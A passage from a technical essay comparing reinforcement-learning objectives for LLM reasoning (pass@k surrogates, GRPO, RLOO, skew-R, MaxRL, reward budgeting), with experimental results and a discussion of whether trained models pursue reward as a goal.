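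These measurements leave out problems of medium difficulty. Those problems have almost no weight in pass@32 but contribute a good deal to the accuracy gradient, and the scores measure agreement with that gradient. The measurements also cover only the last hidden layer's parameters.

A training run avoids both difficulties. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 MATH problems, repeated the run five times, and tested the resulting models on 500 other problems.

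| Training step | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Accuracy fell by 2.40 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, each give or take about half a point. The gradients began to conflict early and mostly grew further apart, as the theory predicts. There was no comparison run trained for accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the fall another objective would have avoided. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the fall, since pass@8 rose.

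The evidence from code is weaker. On the HumanEval benchmark, 5.6% of problem pairs interfered negatively for one model, and on the MBPP benchmark, 23.3% did for a different model. But two of the five strongest cases on HumanEval are pairs of problems that the model solved on every sampled attempt. The true gradient of ρ on such a problem is close to zero, so these two cases are probably mostly sampling noise.

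Training for pass@k does not always reduce accuracy. It raised accuracy substantially in the experiments of Matrenok and colleagues, whose models had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model that already solves 70% of its test problems has less room to improve on all problems at once, which may be why the conflict between pass@k and accuracy appears there.

The run succeeded for someone whose target is pass@8, despite the lost accuracy, but failed for someone who used the pass@8 objective as a regulariser to get better single answers on new problems. It failed as a regulariser because accuracy fell on problems outside the training set. Regularisers often reduce accuracy on the training problems, so a fall there would not have counted against it. If some users make eight checked attempts and the rest take one answer, the trained model has the higher average success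 rate only when more than 59% of users make eight attempts.

The paper suggests limiting the pass@k weights, giving less weight to interfering prompts, or blocking the part of an update that would lower accuracy. It does not test these remedies. The third would make the target pass@k subject to a floor on accuracy, which is neither a pure surrogate for pass@k nor accuracy with a regulariser.

### Identical updates, different advice

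The choice of description cannot change what training encourages. An update depends on the sampled answers, their marks and a formula, and calling √(ρ(1 − ρ)) a regulariser or part of a surrogate does not alter the formula. With the same starting model, prompts and random numbers, the updates and the trained model are the same under both descriptions, so no test of that model could show that one description was right and the other wrong.

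The argument seems sound to the extent that everything else stays the same. It doesn't cover skew-R and GRPO for pass@2 with small groups, where the formulas differ. It also doesn't cover what to do when somebody has to make a decision.

Suppose a team has trained with the shared objective and wants to go further in the same direction. If it reads the objective as regularisation, it raises the strength of the extra term, say from 1 to 1.5, whereas if it reads the objective as a surrogate, it raises k, say from 2 to 3. In the population limit, GRPO for pass@k has the gradient weight (1 − ρ)^(k−1)/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), so we can compare the results directly.

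| Gradient weight relative to ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 3.00 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Strength raised to 1.5 | 3.67 | 1 | −0.33 |
| k raised to 3 | 5.40 | 1 | 0.07 |

The stronger regulariser makes the model worse on prompts it nearly always solves. Raising k instead reduces the training weight on those prompts to almost nothing and greatly increases it on the difficult ones.

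The readings also lead to different choices when the data change. With ten times as many training problems, somebody who added the term to prevent overfitting should weaken it, while somebody whose users make two attempts should keep it as it is. If the model does well on training problems and badly on new ones, somebody who holds the regularisation reading should strengthen the term. Under the surrogate reading, this gap is no reason to change the term, but it is a reason to add an ordinary regulariser such as a KL penalty.

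Even when the data, k and the strength are fixed, the description can affect which model people use, because someone has to pick one of the saved models. In the pass@8 run above, choosing by accuracy would keep the model from step 0, before any training, while choosing by pass@8 would keep the one from step 500.

### Whether the model pursues the objective

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the kind of inference that goes from "training maximises pass@2" to "the model is trying to get one of two attempts right". In the policy-gradient methods Turner discusses, reward determines which of the computations behind an action become stronger. An agent rewarded for putting trash away may come to care about trash being put away, and nothing in the procedure requires it to care about the reward. Turner adds that selecting for high reward also selects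 for whatever reliably goes along with it, so we can't tell from the selection alone which of these the agent will pursue. For example, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly pursue other things.

The gap is wider for these objectives than for reward in general. A function such as arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)) exists only in the analysis of the training program. The program itself counts the correct answers in a group and scales the updates. The model writes each answer without seeing the others or being told k. If a model trained for pass@2 spreads its guesses, it does so because training changed the probabilities of its answers, which doesn't require the model to have any notion of a second attempt.

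Turner's argument does not dispute the mathematics. RLOO's training updates climb ρ whatever goals the model learns. A reader's review on the essay's page draws a similar distinction. It says that the essay correctly rejects the view that reward is the agent's target by definition, and leaves open whether there are good arguments for expecting reward-seeking agents.

Others think Turner went too far. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in October 2024, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones. *Two notions of a goal*, from December 2025, takes a middle position. It distinguishes *target states*, which an agent's actions aim at, from a *success metric*, which the agent's learning optimises. It agrees with Turner that agents typically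 don't learn to pursue reward as such, but holds that reward is still a success metric and not just a mechanical cause of the agent's habits.

One reason given is that an agent that keeps learning has to weigh acting on what it knows against finding out more, and needs a common measure to compare the two. That reason applies less clearly to a language model whose training ends before people use it. The distinction between a success metric and a target state still fits this case well, because pass@2 can be the success metric of the training without being a target state of the model.

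Language models complicate Turner's original argument, as Turner has since acknowledged. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could be present early enough for training to strengthen them. This makes reward-seeking more plausible, but it doesn't favour either description of the objective, because both involve the same marks and the same updates. The description could make a difference if it were included in the model's input, for instance in a prompt that mentions a second attempt. The training data would then differ, and the argument from identical updates would not apply.

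## What training experiments show

Experiments can test the reasons people give for expecting the training to help, because those reasons lead to different predictions. Experiments can't show which description of √(ρ(1 − ρ)) is correct.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose somebody replaces RLOO or GRPO with a rule that favours hard prompts, such as skew-R or direct training for pass@k, and the model improves.

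One explanation is that the new rule prevents overfitting. If so, the model should score higher on unseen problems by the original metric, normally pass@1, and may score lower on the training problems. The benefit should shrink as the supply of fresh training problems grows, because a model can't memorise the answer to a problem it sees only once.

If the rule helps because its objective is a good surrogate for pass@k, the gain should appear at the k chosen for training, possibly with losses at other values of k. The gain should not depend much on whether the training problems repeat.

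Another explanation, which neither description covers, is that RLOO updates the model only weakly on prompts it rarely solves, so training may stall before the model learns to solve them. A rule with stronger updates on those prompts could get past the stall, and would then improve every metric, including pass@1, even with unlimited fresh problems.

These explanations are compatible, and a rule could help in all three ways at once.

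### Arithmetic with a small model

Thrampoulidis and colleagues ran two experiments, which they describe as preliminary. The first used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions of the form "What is a × b + c × d?". After a short round of supervised training, the model made eight passes through 50,000 such questions, giving eight answers to each. There was one update per batch and no KL penalty, so the conditions were close to those of the derivation. In the test, the model answered each of 500 new questions 128 times.

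One set of runs multiplied GRPO's advantages by (1 − ρ̂)^(k−1), for k from 1 to 5. This is plain GRPO at k = 1 and skew-R at k = 2. Raising k generally improved pass@k at large numbers of attempts and lowered it at small numbers, and each further increase in k had less effect. The surrogate explanation predicts this trade-off. The overfitting explanation predicts better single answers on new questions, but these got worse. However, a model this small may not have overfitted 50,000 questions even without a regulariser, and if so, regularisation could not have helped by reducing overfitting.

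In a second set of runs, which compared different rules, GRPO for pass@2 beat skew-R at most numbers of attempts, so the difference between their formulas in small groups was enough to change the result. When the target was pass@3, skew-R did better at four or more attempts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggest that the unbiased rule may be noisier in that case, or may cut off the easier prompts too abruptly.

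The variant with an entropy bonus, at λ = 1, had the best pass@1 of the modified rules but fell behind with more attempts. This fits its gradient weights, which stay closer to GRPO's on prompts that the model nearly always solves. The comparison did not include plain GRPO, so it can't show that the entropy bonus improved accuracy.

### Contest mathematics

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the harder levels of the MATH dataset, again with eight answers per prompt. It compared GRPO, skew-R and the blended rule from *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, with its pass@k part set to k = 4. The test problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another American school competition. The scores below are percentages averaged over the three tests.

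| Attempts | GRPO | Blended rule | Skew-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| 16 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 48.4 |
| 64 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| 128 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| 256 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 74.4 |

These results fit neither description of skew-R well. If the extra term were a regulariser that improves accuracy on new problems, skew-R should have beaten GRPO at one attempt, and if the objective were a good surrogate for pass@2, it should have done so at two. It trailed GRPO at both, and led only at 128 and 256 attempts. The blended rule also trailed GRPO on pass@4, which it partly targets.

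With eight answers per prompt, skew-R's objective was fairly close to pass@2, as far as Davis and Recht's formula applies. By that formula, skew-R's scaled payoffs for one, two and four correct answers out of eight are 0.28, 0.47 and 0.73. For pass@2 they are 0.25, 0.46 and 0.79, and for GRPO 0.16, 0.28 and 0.50. A defender of the surrogate reading could blame small groups more plausibly when there were four answers per prompt, because skew-R's objective was then closer to log ρ than to pass@2.

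It applies only roughly here, because the run made 32 updates on each batch of answers and used clipping. The competition problems are also harder than the training problems, so a rule could do well at pass@2 on problems like those in MATH and still lose on AIME.

The experiment did not fairly test the overfitting explanation either. Training lasted 40 steps, a little more than two passes through the data, which left little time for memorising.

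Skew-R's lead at 256 attempts is also very small. Its model solved 77 of the 100 problems (30 in each of the two AIME tests and 40 in AMC) at least once in 256 attempts, and GRPO's solved 75. Skew-R's model solved two more than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and one more on AMC, but one fewer on AIME 2025. If the models differed on only those four problems, a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time. Skew-R may explore more widely, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues take this result as a sign that it does, but a lead of two problems is weak evidence.

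### Image classification from a standing start

MaxRL, which approximates training on log ρ, has been tested more extensively. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in four settings, all with one update per batch.

The first experiment uses ImageNet, where a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers had the network sample a class and gave it a reward of 1 if the class was right. Classifiers are not normally trained this way, but here log ρ is the usual cross-entropy objective with its sign reversed, so one can maximise it exactly and see how close MaxRL comes.

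The ResNet-50 started from random parameters, so its initial success probability was about 0.001. REINFORCE with a baseline barely learned, and its success probability was still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps. GRPO improved with more samples per image but stayed well behind. MaxRL caught up with cross-entropy when it had at least 1,024 samples per image.

This supports the optimisation explanation, although REINFORCE may have failed partly because its steps were too small. The gradient of ρ is ρ times the gradient of log ρ. When ρ is about 0.001 on every image, the two average gradients point in nearly the same direction, but the gradient of ρ is about 1,000 times shorter. The researchers tried learning rates up to ten times the one they settled on, which was not enough to make up the difference. They attribute REINFORCE's failure to its very small gradients and say that models with some prior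 training may not have the same problem.

Another run maximised √ρ. Its gradient weights match GRPO's on hard examples, apart from a factor of 2, but do not rise again on easy ones as GRPO's do. It did better than GRPO and worse than MaxRL, which beat it at pass@128 with a 128th of the samples. This suggests that the extra weight GRPO gives to easy examples hurts its performance, and that weighting hard examples more steeply than 1/√ρ helps further.

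### Fresh mazes and repeated word problems

The next two settings bear most directly on the predictions, because one used fresh data and the other repeated the same data many times.

For the fresh data, Tajwar and colleagues generated a million mazes on a 17-by-17 grid. They first taught a transformer with about 3 million parameters the format from worked examples, then trained it for 20,000 steps, each on 32 mazes with 128 attempts per maze. That comes to 640,000 mazes, so none had to appear twice. They tested the model on 256 other mazes.

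The repeated-data experiment used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model from Hugging Face, and trained it on the school word problems of GSM8K. Training went through the same problems about 50 times, with 128 answers per problem each time. The test used a corrected version of GSM8K's test set.

Both settings included direct training for pass@16 with Walder and Karkhanis's method. They also included GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over different outputs, correct or not.

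| Training rule | Mazes: pass@1 / @16 / @256 | Word problems: pass@1 / @16 / @1024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 / 41.3 / 43.0 | 29.3 / 40.1 / 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 / 51.7 / 54.0 | 31.1 / 42.4 / 51.6 |
| Pass@16 training | 74.5 / 76.7 / 77.9 | 30.7 / 53.6 / 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 / 92.2 / 94.3 | 33.2 / 60.3 / 83.4 |

Pass@16 training raised pass@1 over GRPO by 1.4 points on the word problems and by 34.9 points on the mazes. For MaxRL, the gains were 3.9 and 44.8 points. If pass@16 training worked mainly by preventing overfitting, it should have raised pass@1 more on the word problems than on the mazes. The results count against that explanation and fit the optimisation explanation, which predicts large pass@1 gains on fresh data.

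The comparison is confounded because the tasks and models differ, and because GRPO did so badly on the mazes that there was a lot of room for improvement. A better test would be to train the same model on 1,000, 30,000 and a million mazes and check whether the gap between the rules narrows.

On the word problems, RLOO and GRPO showed signs of overfitting, with their best pass@1 coming after about ten passes through the data. MaxRL started more slowly, overtook them after about thirty passes, and was still improving at the end. A regulariser would produce this pattern, but MaxRL was designed to maximise likelihood, not to penalise accuracy. An objective can apparently resist overfitting without a separate regularisation term.

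The model trained with GRPO solved only 3.4 percentage points more of the mazes with 256 attempts than with one, because it had come to solve each maze either almost always or almost never. Repeated data can't explain this either, since the model never saw the same maze twice.

The experiments give the surrogate explanation mixed support. Pass@16 training beat GRPO at pass@16 by 35.4 points on the mazes and 13.5 on the word problems, with no loss at pass@1. But MaxRL beat pass@16 training at pass@16 by 15.5 and 6.7 points, although it doesn't target pass@16 specifically. Tajwar and colleagues note this, and also that REINFORCE, which trains for pass@1 directly, loses to MaxRL at pass@1. Evidently, maximising a metric directly is not always the best way to raise it when training stops short of the optimum.

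One possible reason is that the gradient weight of pass@16 falls so quickly. It drops from 16 at ρ = 0 to 0.08 at ρ = 0.3, so a prompt that the model solves three times in ten contributes almost nothing to the gradient. MaxRL's weight at ρ = 0.3 is still about 3.3.

The pass@16 objective doesn't explain the maze model's behaviour very well either. The model's pass@1 was 97% of its pass@16, so it succeeded nearly every time on the mazes it could solve. But a model that solves a maze half the time already has a pass@16 of 0.99998 on that maze, so improving further barely raises the objective. The extra reliability probably came from what the model learned on other mazes.

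The entropy bonus is a useful comparison because almost anyone would call it a regulariser. On the word problems, it scored slightly higher than pass@16 training with a single attempt, 31.1 to 30.7, but 24 points lower with 1,024 attempts. Someone who compared only the pass@1 scores might conclude that the two methods have the same effect.

GRPO and RLOO pushed most of the word problems used in training towards being solved on every attempt or on none, while MaxRL kept many in between. In both settings, the model trained with MaxRL also continued to produce at least one correct answer on a larger share of the training problems, so it had more to learn from.

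A separate set of maze runs varied the number of attempts per maze. These runs used larger batches and went through the million mazes about 2.3 times. RLOO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 4. With 4 attempts, MaxRL gives the hardest mazes at most three times the weight of the easiest, so a modest change in weights improved the model more than using 32 times as many attempts did.

### Larger language models

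The fourth setting used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 1,000 steps, or roughly five passes, on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers each. On the four main benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. With many attempts, GRPO's models lost ground to the original models, as other researchers had found, while MaxRL's models beat both the original and the GRPO-trained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. MaxRL's models needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer answers to reach the coverage that GRPO's models had with many attempts.

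Only a user with a perfect checker gets that saving. Choosing the most common answer doesn't require one, and the 4-billion-parameter model also scored higher under MaxRL when its answers were chosen that way. With thousands of answers per problem, its score rose from 72.4% under GRPO to 74.0% under MaxRL on MATH-500, from 27.2% to 28.7% on Minerva, and from 7% to 14% on BeyondAIME. On AIME 2025 it rose from 23.3% to 26.7%, which is one more problem out of 30.

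Tajwar and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model directly for pass@4, pass@8 and pass@16. MaxRL matched or beat all three, and on the two hardest benchmarks it scored highest at every number of attempts. They evaluated at a lower sampling temperature than they used in training, which concentrates sampling on a model's most probable outputs. The pass@k they measured is therefore not exactly the one that training was meant to raise.

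Walder and Karkhanis found a clear benefit from matching k to the number of attempts on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, while Matrenok and colleagues found almost none on OLMo and Qwen models. The benefit may depend on the model, or on how much it has left to learn.

The choice of models also limits what one can infer from the other experiments. Both of Thrampoulidis and colleagues' experiments used Qwen2.5, and all of Tajwar and colleagues' runs on models above a billion parameters used Qwen3. A quirk of how Alibaba trained these models could affect all of these results.

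### Reward budgeting

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tests what is essentially MaxRL's rule on a second family. The method splits a fixed total reward of 1 equally among each prompt's correct answers, then subtracts the group's average reward. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.375 and each wrong one gets −0.125. MaxRL's advantages would be 3 and −1, which are eight times as large. With 0/1 rewards and a fixed group size, the two rules differ only by this constant factor.

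Jia and colleagues reached the rule while working on a different problem, that training often stops improving early. They wanted to weaken the training signal from prompts that the model already solves often. Many other researchers blame this problem on a loss of entropy and try to keep the model's outputs varied.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, until validation accuracy levelled off. Adding reward budgeting to six existing methods raised the average score across five benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points for Qwen and 2.9 to 5.8 points for Llama, depending on the method. The score fell in only one of the 60 individual comparisons, by 0.2 points.

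The consistency is impressive, but each configuration was trained only once, and the scores are hard to interpret. Llama's scores are pass@8. Qwen's are labelled "mean accuracy" over eight answers, yet every one of its AMC and AIME scores corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 40 or 30. Averages over eight answers would rarely all do that, so these scores may also be pass@8, or another measure that marks each problem as either right or wrong. If they are pass@8, the benchmark results don't show whether single answers improved, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

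In an ablation on Qwen, removing GRPO's KL penalty, a standard regulariser, changed the average score by only 0.4 points. Adding reward budgeting raised the score by 6.7 points with the penalty and 5.4 without it, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on the penalty.

Skew-R's objective with groups of eight is close to that of reward budgeting, whose scaled payoffs for one, two and four correct answers are 0.34, 0.53 and 0.76. Skew-R's small gain over GRPO is therefore puzzling, but the length of training may explain it. MaxRL was behind at first on the word problems, and its smaller Qwen3 model also trailed GRPO at pass@1 before catching up. Thrampoulidis and colleagues' 40-step run could easily have ended before any such crossover.

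### Does the benefit come from keeping outputs varied?

If these rules helped mainly by keeping outputs varied, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggest for skew-R, the more successful rules should keep entropy higher.

In Tajwar and colleagues' runs on Qwen3, MaxRL kept entropy higher than GRPO did. In Jia and colleagues' runs on a larger Qwen3 model, the same rule usually lowered entropy relative to the method it modified. Scores rose in both cases, so the gain did not require higher entropy.

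Jia and colleagues also tested whether raising entropy is enough to improve accuracy. They added an entropy bonus to either the loss or the reward for the first 500 steps, then returned to plain GRPO for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither run ended with higher accuracy than a run without a bonus. These bonuses were temporary, though, and the permanent one in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments brought a modest improvement. Entropy also measures variety among correct answers, which could matter more than variety among wrong ones.

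### Whether the division by the standard deviation matters

Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a scaling study in which Khatri and colleagues found RLOO competitive with GRPO, so replacing ρ with 2 arcsin √ρ brought no clear advantage.

The smaller experiments mostly gave similar results. GRPO beat RLOO by 1.8 points at pass@1 on the word problems. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO without its KL penalty averaged 60.3, and the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation averaged 60.1. On Llama, that version scored five points higher than GRPO, but it also doesn't divide by answer length, and GRPO had a KL penalty there, so the gap may not come from the standard deviation.

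This is less surprising for groups of eight or sixteen answers, where GRPO's objective is close to plain accuracy, than for the word problems, which used groups of 128. Apparently, either the arcsine's extra weight on hard prompts is too mild to make much difference, or its extra weight on easy prompts cancels the benefit. The ImageNet experiment with √ρ suggests the second.

Parts of the algorithm that don't appear in F can matter as much. According to Jia and colleagues, Khatri and colleagues also found that a method called GSPO reached a higher estimated ceiling than one called DAPO. Both methods divide by the standard deviation in the same way, so the difference must come from something else, such as how they limit each update. In Jia and colleagues' own, much smaller runs, DAPO scored higher than GSPO on both models.
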